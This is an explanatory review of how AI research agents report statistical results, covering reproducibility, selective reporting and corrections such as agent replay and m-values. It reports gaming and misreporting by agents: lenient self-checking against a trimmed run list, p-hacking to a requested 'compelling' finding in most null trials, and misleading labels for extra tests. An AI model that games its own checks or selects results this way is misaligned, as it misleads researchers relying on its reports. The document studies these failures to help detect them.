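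Lee and colleagues inspected 64 runs by AI agents that check their own research and found overly lenient self-checking in 58. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four out of the program that launched them. It then checked for completeness against the launch list instead of the original plan, so it found 41 of 41 runs complete.

### A traceable number from a bad analysis

Provenance shows where a number came from, but the analysis behind it can still be wrong. In the VERITAS runs that adjusted for tumor grade, a perfect audit trail would have shown that the p-value came from the stated regression, although that regression was wrong for the hypothesis.

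Some VERITAS runs generated data. If an agent invented the pupils' scores this way, the reported p-value would still match the results file, and the checker could certify it. To catch this, someone would have to trace the p-value past the results file to the original scores.

Even a system designed to record how each result was produced can miss a basic error. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes Brain Researcher, a platform that records the plan, tools, outputs and checks behind each claim about brain scans. One team used it to test whether schizophrenia affects connections between brain networks more than connections within them. After a server fault, a general-purpose agent took over and counted every significant result as support for the hypothesis, including results in the opposite direction, so support appeared almost universal.

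The automated review missed the mistake. A human reviewer found it by reading the code and outputs, and the team added a check that the direction of a result matches the hypothesis. After the correction, the 12 comparisons that used two common measures of connection supported the hypothesis, and the 12 that used the other two measures did not.

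## What does a second analyst need to reproduce the result?

A complete report can still be wrong. Some VERITAS runs adjusted for tumor grade when testing whether brain tumors without the IDH mutation have a larger contrast-enhancing region. A second analyst with the same data and model would get the same p-value of 0.593. An analyst with only the data and the hypothesis would probably compare tumors with and without the mutation directly and get a p-value of about 10⁻²⁸.

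### The wrong model, calculated correctly

Adjusting for a variable means comparing cases with the same value of it. This helps when the variable is a confounder, such as keenness when pupils volunteer for a school's new program.

Adjusting for a variable can hide a real effect when the variable is a mediator, a step through which the cause produces the effect. Suppose the new program works by getting pupils to read three more hours a week at home, and each hour adds 2 points to their scores. The extra hours account for the whole 6-point difference. An analyst who compared only pupils with equal reading hours would find no difference and might conclude that the program was useless.

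Stoffl and colleagues say that grade is a mediator in the tumor example, because tumors without the mutation tend to be of the grade that enhances the most. The agents used this model:

log(1 + enhancing volume) ~ IDH status + grade

They had identified grade as a possible confounder and adjusted for it, apparently without considering whether it was a mediator. Stoffl and colleagues suggest having agents draw a diagram of causes and effects before choosing which variables to adjust for.

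The adjusted result was also too imprecise to support the "no" that the runs returned. Converted back from logarithms, the 95% interval extends from about 47% lower to 44% higher (for 1 plus the volume in milliliters), so a substantial difference between tumors of the same grade was still possible.

Adjusting for grade is sometimes appropriate. Another hypothesis in the same benchmark is that tumors without the mutation have a larger *share* of enhancing tissue even after adjustment for grade, and the reference analysis supports it. To judge the adjustment, a reader has to compare the model's formula with the question. The formula shows that the model included grade and the plan shows why, but the four elements include neither the formula nor the plan.

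### Items beyond the four elements

A second analyst needs seven more items to repeat an analysis without guessing.

| Item | What to report | A problem that can occur without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion rules | Exact eligibility limits, and the number of cases left out for each reason | Six ophthalmology runs lost 184 eyes that lay on a boundary |
| Variable definitions | Units, categories, transformations, and which group is coded as 1 | Nobody can tell which tumors the coefficient of -0.137 favors |
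| Covariates | The full model formula and the reason for each adjustment | A p-value of 10⁻²⁸ becomes 0.593 |
| Missing data | How the file marks missing values, and whether the analysis dropped them or filled them in | The software treats a code for "no answer" as a real value |
| Code | The script that produced the result, with any random seed | The script includes a variable that the plan left out |
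| Software | Names, versions and settings | Two programs apply different corrections |
| Data access | The location and version of the data, and who may use them | Nobody can rerun the analysis |

Many published papers leave out some of the details a second analyst needs. Kubota and colleagues note that the handling of missing values, the weighting and the coding of survey questions often become clear only when someone tries to write the code.

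*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* gives a detailed example. Claude Code and Codex tried to reproduce 72 coefficients from a 2014 study of immigration and support for social policy. Neither the article nor its supplement explained four choices:

- how to treat 999,996, the code for "no answer" in a question about household income
- how to fill in self-employment for people outside the labor force
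- how to convert the education codes of two survey years into three levels
- which country to use as the baseline

The sample for an outcome could change by up to about 1,000 people depending on how an agent resolved these ambiguities. The income code alone could greatly distort average income. If 20 out of 1,000 people had that code and the others earned 30,000 on average, treating the code as an income would raise the average to about 49,400.

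With only the methods description, the agents matched about 1% of the coefficients exactly, but got the direction and significance right for 69% (Claude Code) and 78% (Codex). With the original script, which specified all four choices, they matched every coefficient. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested the same two agents on 221 tasks with the original data and code, and also concludes that they are becoming reliable at running existing analyses.

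Code is the most valuable thing to have for reproducing a result exactly, but it is not always enough. If an analysis uses random numbers, the second analyst also needs the seed, the number that starts the random sequence. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), 83% of research agent systems release their code, but only 38% release seeds and execution traces.

### The files VERITAS saves

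VERITAS saves most of this information automatically.

| Phase | Saved file | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Transcript of the agents' discussion | The reasons for their choices |
| Planning | Analysis plan | Whether the test suits the question and the data can answer it |
| Planning | Power analysis | Whether the sample is large enough |
| Outlining structures in scans | Request to the image model | Whether it asked for the right structures and scans |
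| Outlining structures in scans | Image model's log | Where the measurements came from |
| Statistics | Python script | Every step of the calculation |
| Statistics | Results file | The p-value, effect size and interval |
| Statistics | Plots | Whether the data look plausible |
| Statistics | Execution logs | What failed and how the agent fixed it |
| Interpretation | Transcript of the discussion | How the agents reached the verdict |
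| Interpretation | Final verdict and evidence label | Whether the conclusion follows from the statistics |

In the tumor example, the plan and the script both contain the adjustment for grade, so an expert could find it, remove it and rerun the analysis. An expert with only the results file could easily miss it.

The required fields in the results file do not cover exclusions, missing data or software versions, so a reader has to work these out from the script or the logs. In the MGMT survival analysis, for example, the plan recommended using only patients with complete records, and the analysis covered 378 of the 396 patients with grade 4 tumors. A reader who saw only the number 378 would not know that 18 patients were left out.

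The second analyst should rerun the saved script instead of giving the question to VERITAS again, because a different p-value from a new VERITAS run would not show that the first one was wrong.

### How far a written description goes

People struggle to reproduce results from written methods too. In *The reproducibility of statistical results in psychological research*, Artner and colleagues (2021) tried to reproduce 232 statistical claims from 46 psychology articles, using the original raw data and following the method sections closely. They reproduced 163 (70%), 18 of them only by departing from the article's description. Many of the successes took long trial and error because the reporting was unclear.

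*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a similar task, using 48 economics and political science papers whose results other researchers had already reproduced with the original code. The agents had to write new code using the data, a description of the methods and the tables with their numbers removed. The three best agents got the sign right for 85% to 91% of the coefficients. More than 80% of the best agent's coefficients were within 1.96 standard errors of the original.

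That second standard is quite lenient. In the school's case, it would accept any difference between about 0.9 and 11.1 points. Kohler and colleagues also used a language model to trace the cause of each error, and it attributed more errors to incomplete descriptions in the papers than to mistakes by the agents.

A system's builders can test an agent's description of its own analysis in the same way. In *AIRepr* (Zeng, Jin and colleagues, 2025), one model, the analyst, wrote code and a step-by-step description of its analysis. A second model, the inspector, received the description and basic context such as the location of the data, and wrote its own code without seeing the analyst's. The analysis counted as reproducible if both programs led to the same result.

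One test covered 1,032 tasks and five analyst models, all now well behind the best. Under standard instructions, reproducible analyses were correct 64.4% of the time on average, compared with 53.5% for those that could not be reproduced. The most common reason an analysis could not be reproduced was a missing step or detail (49.9%). In another 33.0% of cases the description contradicted the code, and in 17.0% it included steps the code did not perform.

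When OpenAI's o3-mini could use the inspector's feedback to revise its analysis after a failed check, its share of reproducible analyses on the hardest set of tasks rose from 55.2% to 71.6%. Two experienced human analysts reached 66.5% on the same tasks.

The humans, though, answered 66.5% of these tasks correctly, while no model exceeded 35.6%. At least 36% of o3-mini's analyses with feedback must therefore have been reproducible and wrong. The inspector can find gaps in a description, but it can also repeat a bad analysis. If the description had included the adjustment for tumor grade, the inspector would probably have adjusted for grade too.

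### Reanalyzing 180 published studies

*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) gave models more freedom. It covered 180 studies from SCORE, a large project that evaluates published claims in these fields. For each study, a model received the paper, a dataset and a short claim, for example that one condition raises an outcome. The model had to choose one reasonable analysis and run it without copying any statistics from the paper. Holtdirk and colleagues converted the results to Cohen's d and averaged five runs per study.

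They counted an effect size as recovered if it was within 0.05 of the original d, and also reported results for a tolerance of 0.20. For the school's d of 0.6, a difference of 5.5 to 6.5 points would count as recovered under the first tolerance, and 4 to 8 points under the second.

| Analyst | Studies with a usable effect size | d within 0.05 | d within 0.20 | Same conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
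| Claude Opus 4.7 | 169 | 24% | 50% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 174 | 34% | 58% | 81% |
| GLM-5.1, an open-weight model | 170 | 31% | 55% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, on studies that people also reanalyzed | 82 | 40% | 65% | 95% |
| People, on the same studies | 82 | 28% | 66% | 83% |

The human results come from Multi100, in which 507 analysts reanalyzed 100 published studies over several years. Those analysts were free to choose any analysis they could defend, while Claude had instructions to follow the paper's methods section, so the results do not mean that Claude was the better analyst. Artner's team, which also tried to follow the original methods, matched far more results than the Multi100 analysts did.

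Agreement on the conclusion is the easiest of the three standards to meet. Every claim stated the direction of an effect that the original study had reported, so a model that always output "same conclusion" would have scored 100%.

The most surprising result came from removing information. Holtdirk and colleagues ran Claude again without the methods sections, and then with only the abstracts.

| What Claude received with the data and claim | d within 0.05 | d within 0.20 |
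|---|---|---|
| Full paper | 24% | 50% |
| Paper without its methods section | 24% | 52% |
| Abstract only | 22% | 46% |

Holtdirk and colleagues suggest that the claim and the structure of the data mostly determined Claude's choices. Once it had found one plausible analysis, further detail had little influence. If so, giving an agent a paper's methods section does not ensure that it will run the same analysis.

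A second analyst may still need written methods. For some studies, the original data were unavailable and Claude received data from a later replication, on which even the original script would usually give a different effect size. The 82 studies that people also reanalyzed mostly had original data, and Claude recovered about 33 of their effect sizes. That leaves only 7 or 8 recoveries among the other 87 studies, where a better description of the methods could have made little difference.

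The comparison was also too small to detect a modest benefit. In 15% of studies, only one of the two models, Claude or GPT-5.5, recovered the effect size. If removing the methods section changed the outcome in the same share of studies, the 95% interval for its effect would extend about 6 percentage points in each direction.

Another possibility is that the methods sections lacked the details Claude needed. This would fit the four undocumented choices in the immigration study and the errors Kohler and colleagues traced to incomplete descriptions. If so, AI-generated reports need more precise methods sections that include the formula and the script.

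### One row per case

The 15% used in the 6-point estimate had to come from a comparison of two models. The exact calculation requires a list showing, for each study, whether Claude recovered the effect size with and without the methods section. Such item-level data contain one row for each study, patient or test question. Holtdirk and colleagues have released their analysis files, so a reader may be able to do the calculation, though this is not possible for many other comparisons.

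In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 claims that a language model performs about as well after being compressed to a smaller size. None of the 16 sources had released results for individual test items on the tasks behind its claim, although three had released them for other tasks.

In his own experiment, Singh tested two versions of the same model, compressed in different ways, on 1,000 math problems. Averaged over five repetitions, they scored 74.28% and 73.70%, a difference of 0.58 percentage points. But on 17.66% of the problems, one version was right and the other wrong, and most of these disagreements canceled out in the totals.

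A paired test compares the two versions problem by problem, so its precision depends on how often they disagree. If the versions are in fact equally accurate, the number of problems needed for an 80% chance of showing that they differ by less than a chosen margin is

problems needed = 6.18 × share of disagreements / margin²

With a disagreement of 17.66% and a margin of 2 percentage points, a claim of equivalence requires about 2,730 problems, so the 1,000 used were too few. A reader who had only the two scores could not do this calculation, because those scores are compatible with any disagreement from 0.58% to 52%. Treating the scores as if they came from separate sets of problems would raise the requirement to about 5,900.

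If the school tests the same pupils before and after the new program, a table with both scores for each pupil would supply the correlation a reader needs to check the paired t-test. For the VERITAS heart comparison, a table of 60 rows would let a reader run both the t-test and the rank-based test. The files VERITAS lists do not include this table, so the reader would have to recalculate each patient's value from the outlined scans.

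### When the data cannot be shared

Data access is often the main obstacle. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* classified 420 claims from 20 papers that its AI systems could not reproduce. Unavailable data accounted for 212 of them, incomplete descriptions of the analysis for 47, and unavailable software for 28. Holtdirk and colleagues also excluded 61 of their 251 candidate studies because the data were missing or private.

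If a hospital can't release its patients' records, other material can support some of the checks.

| Substitute | What an outsider can check | What the outsider still cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| One row per patient, without identifying details | Any test that uses those columns | Errors made before the table was complete |
| Size, average and standard deviation of each group | A t-test for separate groups | Extreme values and rank-based tests |
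| Sample size, averages, standard deviations and correlations of all variables | A linear regression | Extreme values and wrong exclusions |
| Artificial data with the same columns | Whether the script runs and follows the plan | Whether the reported result is right |
| A rerun by an independent person with access | Whether that person got the same numbers | The data themselves |

Removing names may not make individual rows safe to publish. One VERITAS hypothesis involved only 13 tumors with a particular genetic change, and someone who knew a patient's age and diagnosis might recognize that patient's row. Group summaries are usually safer, although very small groups can also reveal information about individuals.

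An independent rerun is the best option when the data must stay inside the hospital. The person doing it should start from the original records, since a rerun from a file the agent prepared would repeat any mistake made in preparing that file. Publishing a hash of the data file would let others with access confirm that they have the same version.

For the tumor example, a six-row table would be enough to expose the problem. Each row would give the number of tumors and the mean and standard deviation of the log-transformed volume for one combination of mutation status and grade. A reader could use the table to calculate the regression with and without grade and see how much the adjustment changed the result, without access to patient records.

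## Can a reader tell whether the result was picked from many?

A second analyst could rerun the school's script on the 60 reading scores, get the same p-value of 0.024, and still be misled. If the agent compared the two groups on many outcomes and reported reading because it had the smallest p-value, 0.024 makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. Selective reporting, as this is called, means choosing which analysis to report because of its result, out of several that the agent tried or could have tried.

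### Twenty tests with nothing to find

Suppose the new program has no effect, and the school recorded 20 unrelated outcomes, such as spelling, attendance and running speed. Each test has a 95% chance of a nonsignificant result. The chance that all 20 are nonsignificant is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance of at least one significant result is 64%.

The chance that the smallest of the 20 p-values is 0.024 or lower is 1 − 0.976²⁰, or 38%. A reader who knew about the other 19 tests would therefore not be impressed by the 0.024. The Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, gives 0.48 here. It is a little stricter than necessary for independent tests.

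Analyses of the same data usually overlap, so twenty versions of the reading comparison, with different exclusions and adjustments, would have a less than 64% chance of producing at least one false positive. The chance would still be above 5%.

### Agents asked for a compelling finding

Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 trials of an employment program that had no effect on any outcome. Each trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes measured after 6 and 12 months. The researchers asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate a team's next study, and let them choose the outcome, the participants and the details of the regression.

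| Agent | Trials in which it reported a significant result |
|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |

The tests themselves were sound. Programs that Luna had written for similar trials gave significant results only 4% to 6% of the time on new data with no effects, about as often as they should. A reader with the data and the script could have reproduced these false findings exactly.

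If the 18 measurements were independent, an agent that tested each one once and always reported the best result would have found a statistically significant one in about 60% of trials. Luna must also have searched across subgroups or versions of the regression. The median number of tests mentioned in the other three agents' reports ranged from 312 to 378.

People also ask for such searches in practice. Users of Meta's agent for product experiments asked it, for example, whether "any 7-day period" gave a significant result. Daley and colleagues found that in a number of sessions the agent suggested techniques such as removing days with unfavorable readings. They don't say how often this happened.

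### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues correct a p-value by measuring how much the agent's choice of analysis depended on the result. Their method has five steps:

1. Save the code for the analysis the agent chose, and its p-value, u.
2. Draw many random subsamples of the data, such as 200 of the 2,000 participants.
3. Run the saved code on each subsample. Call the subsample favorable if its p-value is u or lower.
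4. Reset the agent, give it the original instructions with one subsample, and record whether it chooses the same analysis. Repeat this for many favorable and unfavorable subsamples.
5. Calculate how much likelier the agent is to choose the analysis when the result looks favorable, and multiply u by that factor, λ (lambda).

The factor comes from Bayes' rule. A valid p-value should be the probability of a result this extreme among the datasets on which the agent would have chosen this analysis:

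P(p ≤ u, given chosen) = P(p ≤ u) × P(chosen, given p ≤ u) / P(chosen)

If the null hypothesis is true and the test is sound, P(p ≤ u) is simply u. The rest of the right-hand side is λ:

λ = P(chosen, given p ≤ u) / P(chosen)

To get P(chosen), let a₁ be the share of favorable subsamples on which the agent chooses the analysis, and a₀ the share of unfavorable ones. Then

P(chosen) = u × a₁ + (1 − u) × a₀

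Suppose the school's agent chose the reading comparison on 60% of favorable subsamples and 20% of unfavorable ones. P(chosen) is 0.024 × 0.6 + 0.976 × 0.2, or 0.21. Dividing 0.6 by 0.21 gives a λ of about 2.9, and the corrected p-value is 0.069. The table shows how the corrected p-value changes with a₀.

| Chosen when favorable | Chosen when unfavorable | λ | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
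| 60% | 60% | 1 | 0.024 |
| 60% | 20% | 2.9 | 0.069 |
| 60% | 2% | 17.7 | 0.42 |
| 60% | 0% | 41.7 | 1 |

In the simulated trials, Luna chose its original analysis again on 10.1% of favorable subsamples but only 0.31% of the others. The median λ was 19. Correction reduced the share of trials with a significant result from 98% to 5.1%.

A correction does not always overturn a finding. Gunsilius and colleagues also gave Luna the data from a well-known 1994 study of minimum wages and employment in fast-food restaurants. The correction raised Luna's reported p-value from 0.025 to 0.043, though the corrected value could be as high as 0.052 given the limited number of replays.

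### Cost and assumptions

Replaying the agent costs far more than running the saved code, which is almost free. The simulated trials took 640 replays each, and the minimum-wage study took 3,000. Miao and colleagues paid $1.68 per run in their study of agents with opposing beliefs. At that rate, 640 replays would cost about $1,075.

The corrected test also misses some real effects. It detected one added effect about half the time, while a test fixed beforehand would detect it 79% of the time. For a larger effect, the rates were 88% and 99%.

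The method assumes that:

- the test would be valid if someone had fixed it in advance
- the people or groups in the data are independent of one another
- nobody changed the instructions after seeing results
- the agent chooses the analysis often enough for replays to find it again
- λ is about the same for the subsamples as for the full data
- the agent describes its analyses accurately and recognizes when two are the same.

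Gunsilius and colleagues call the last of these "trust your agent". Relying on that trust is awkward in a method meant for readers who don't trust the agent, especially since agents often misdescribe their own code in their papers. A stronger model can check the descriptions, as one did for the minimum-wage study.

The assumption about λ is harder to check. An effect on another outcome might be obvious in 2,000 people but undetectable in 200, so the agent might switch to that outcome only when it has the full data, and running more replays does not solve this problem.

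The school could not use the method at all. A tenth of its 60 pupils is six, too few for a meaningful comparison.

### Why the agents' own corrections failed

Agents sometimes correct for multiple tests without being asked. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1 Sol counted 26 analyses and applied the Holm correction, which, like Bonferroni, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. This raised the p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. The replay correction gave 0.053.

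A Bonferroni or Holm correction is valid only if the list of analyses is fixed before anyone sees the data and includes everything the agent might have reported. Sol counted the analyses it happened to run. In replays on subsamples of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194, and in at least a quarter of the replays it chose an analysis that was not among the original 26. The replays produced 129 different analyses. Correcting for 38 would have been enough to raise the p-value to 1, so correcting for a valid list would have made the test useless.

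The agents also applied their corrections inconsistently. In the simulated trials, Luna corrected only 58% of its significant findings, while the other three agents corrected nearly all of theirs. None of the four returned a corrected p-value as its headline result. Depending on the agent, the corrected value appeared in the opening of only 7% to 25% of the reports on significant findings, so someone who read only the opening would usually have missed it.

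Explicitly telling the agent to account for everything it has tried may work better. In Liu's tests, this sharply reduced false alarms, but the agents also missed more real signals.

### Opposing beliefs and the m-value

Miao and colleagues also traced how agents with opposing beliefs reached opposing conclusions, although all had instructions to analyze the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 models in ten rounds of ten, seeing its earlier results as it went.

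In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly the same average results. The gap grew over later rounds, and again when each agent chose its final model. In one case, two agents testing whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state found almost the same small negative effect. The agent with the anti-immigration belief took this as evidence that it does, while the other attributed the effect to differences between countries and adjusted for them. Opposing agents still reached opposing results when the researchers shuffled the immigration figures to remove any real relationship.

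The AI and human reviewers who passed most of these reports could not have noticed the selection, because they saw only the analysis each agent reported, without the other 99.

Miao and colleagues therefore propose the m-value, which measures how unusual a result is among the defensible analyses of the same data. It equals twice the share of analyses with a result at least as high as the reported one, or twice the share with a result at least as low, whichever is smaller. If 40 of 1,000 defensible analyses of the school's data gave a difference of 6 points or more, the m-value would be 0.08.

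For the immigration question, they spent about $100 collecting 4,392 analyses that had passed the AI review, from agents with positive, negative and neutral beliefs. The middle 95% of results ranged from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one. They then compared 897 analyses by human teams with this collection. If the human analyses had been typical of it, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among the human analyses with significant results, 40% did.

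The m-value depends on which agents supplied the analyses. Adding agents with extreme anti-immigration beliefs would make negative results look more ordinary, even with the same data. An unusual result can also be correct. If most agents in the VERITAS brain tumor example had adjusted for grade, the correct analysis would have had a low m-value.

A result can also be typical and still have been picked from many. Gunsilius and colleagues asked Luna for the most compelling finding for a pro-immigration think tank. Luna tested six outcomes and chose the one with "the clearest negative estimate." In its log, it described the extra tests as a "breadth check." The result had an unremarkable m-value of 0.23, but replays gave a λ of 2.42, which raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030. The m-value holds the data fixed and varies the analysis, so it cannot show that an agent would have chosen differently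 on other data.

### Why the studies disagree

Other studies of many AI analysts reached different conclusions about how easily agents can be steered.

| Study | Main models | Effect of a stated belief | Effect of asking for a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Reported results moved toward the belief | Not tested |
| Bertran and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, two Qwen models | Small | Support for the hypothesis 34 to 66 points higher than with a skeptical prompt |
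| *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Estimates barely moved | Estimates barely moved, but Claude Code's verdicts changed |
| Gunsilius and colleagues | GPT-6-Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 | None in the two models tested | False findings in 54% to 98% of trials |

Part of the disagreement comes from the age of the models. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with Sonnet 4.6 and got much the same result as Miao and colleagues. With Sonnet 5.5 and Luna, no agent reported a significant result in the direction of its assigned belief.

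The studies also measured different things. Miao and colleagues compared the single result each agent chose to report. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* averaged all the estimates in a run, about 53 for Claude Code, so an agent could pick the most convenient estimate without changing the average.

With neutral instructions, 2 of Claude Code's 20 runs concluded that immigration reduces support for social policy. When the researchers told it to select the results closest to that hypothesis, 18 of 20 runs reached that conclusion. The share of estimates that were significant and negative rose only from 19% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance. For Codex, the number of runs supporting the hypothesis rose only from 3 to 5.

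Many of the supportive verdicts came from runs whose plans didn't define what would count as support. Under the confirmatory instruction, 12 of Claude Code's 20 plans had no rule for turning estimates into a verdict, and at least 10 of those 12 runs ended in a supportive verdict. With neutral instructions, 9 plans had no rule, and only 2 of those 9 runs ended in a supportive verdict.

With recent models, asking for a particular kind of result therefore seems riskier than stating a belief. But the same model can behave differently from task to task. On the minimum-wage data, Sonnet 5.5 refused to lead with the smallest of about 30 p-values, and its λ was almost exactly 1. In the simulated trials, it reported a false finding 74% of the time.

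### What the report has to add

To judge whether an agent selected its result from many, a reader also needs the agent's instructions, a plan fixed beforehand, the number of analyses run and the log.

The report should include every message the agent received, not just the first. These messages help little in recomputing a p-value, but support among Claude Code's verdicts rose from 10% to 90% after a change visible only in the prompt. Bertran and colleagues argue that researchers should disclose prompts just as they do code and data. Later messages matter because a user who sees a disappointing result and asks for another subgroup is also selecting, and replaying the agent does not correct for that.

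A plan fixed before the agent sees the data is the most useful of the four, because the choice of analysis cannot then have depended on the p-value. The two probabilities in λ are therefore equal, so λ is 1 and the reported p-value needs no correction.

The agent has to write its analysis plan before it opens the data. In the minimum-wage replays, 94% of the agents inspected the data in the first tenth of their work, and 98% ran an analysis before saving any script. A plan written after that could describe the analysis that had worked. The system can prevent this by saving the plan with a time stamp before releasing the data.

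The plan should name the outcome, the exclusions, the full model and the rule for the verdict. The report should mark anything that was not in the plan. Claude Code's plans implied about 20 models per run on average, less than half the number it ran. Extra analyses can be useful checks, but a reader needs to know which result was planned.

The number of analyses gives a reader a rough idea of how much searching was done. The count should include every run on the question, not only the one that produced the report. The school could run its agent ten times for about $17, at $1.68 per run, and keep the most favorable report. That run's log could be complete without including the other nine.

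The log lets a reader check the number, see the results the agent left out, and confirm that the plan came first. Few readers will go through hundreds of analyses by hand, but a program can search for warning signs. Meta now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or time periods, and for exclusions made or experiments extended after seeing the results. Its agent may explore freely when looking for a fault, but Daley and colleagues say that decisions to launch a product should rest on metrics, success criteria and a duration fixed before the experiment.

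### Choices that leave no trace in the log

One objection to relying on logs is that they record what the agent tried, but not what it would have chosen on other data. An agent that runs only one test can still select a result by choosing that test based on the data.

Suppose the school's agent looks at the average scores of boys and girls separately, sees that the program seems to have helped girls more, and tests only the girls. If the program had seemed to help boys more, it would have tested only the boys. If the program does nothing and the agent always picks the group with the stronger apparent effect, it will find a significant result 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, of the time. That is almost twice the stated 5%, but the log contains only one test, so a Bonferroni correction would not change the p-value.

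The objection is right, so a count of one test does not prove that the p-value is valid. But the log would still show that the agent looked at the averages before choosing the test. A reader would then know that the choice could have depended on the data, but not how much.

Replaying the agent can answer that second question if the dataset is large enough. Outside readers will often lack the data, and the company may have withdrawn the model by the time they try. The people who produce the report can more easily run the replays and publish a₁, a₀ and the corrected p-value.

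For a small study, planning the test in advance is the better choice. Here, fixing the reading comparison in advance would keep all 60 pupils in the test. The school could instead let the agent explore the scores of half the pupils and then run one fixed test on the other half. The p-value from that test would need no correction, but if the true effect were d = 0.6, the chance of detecting it would fall from about 63% to 35%.
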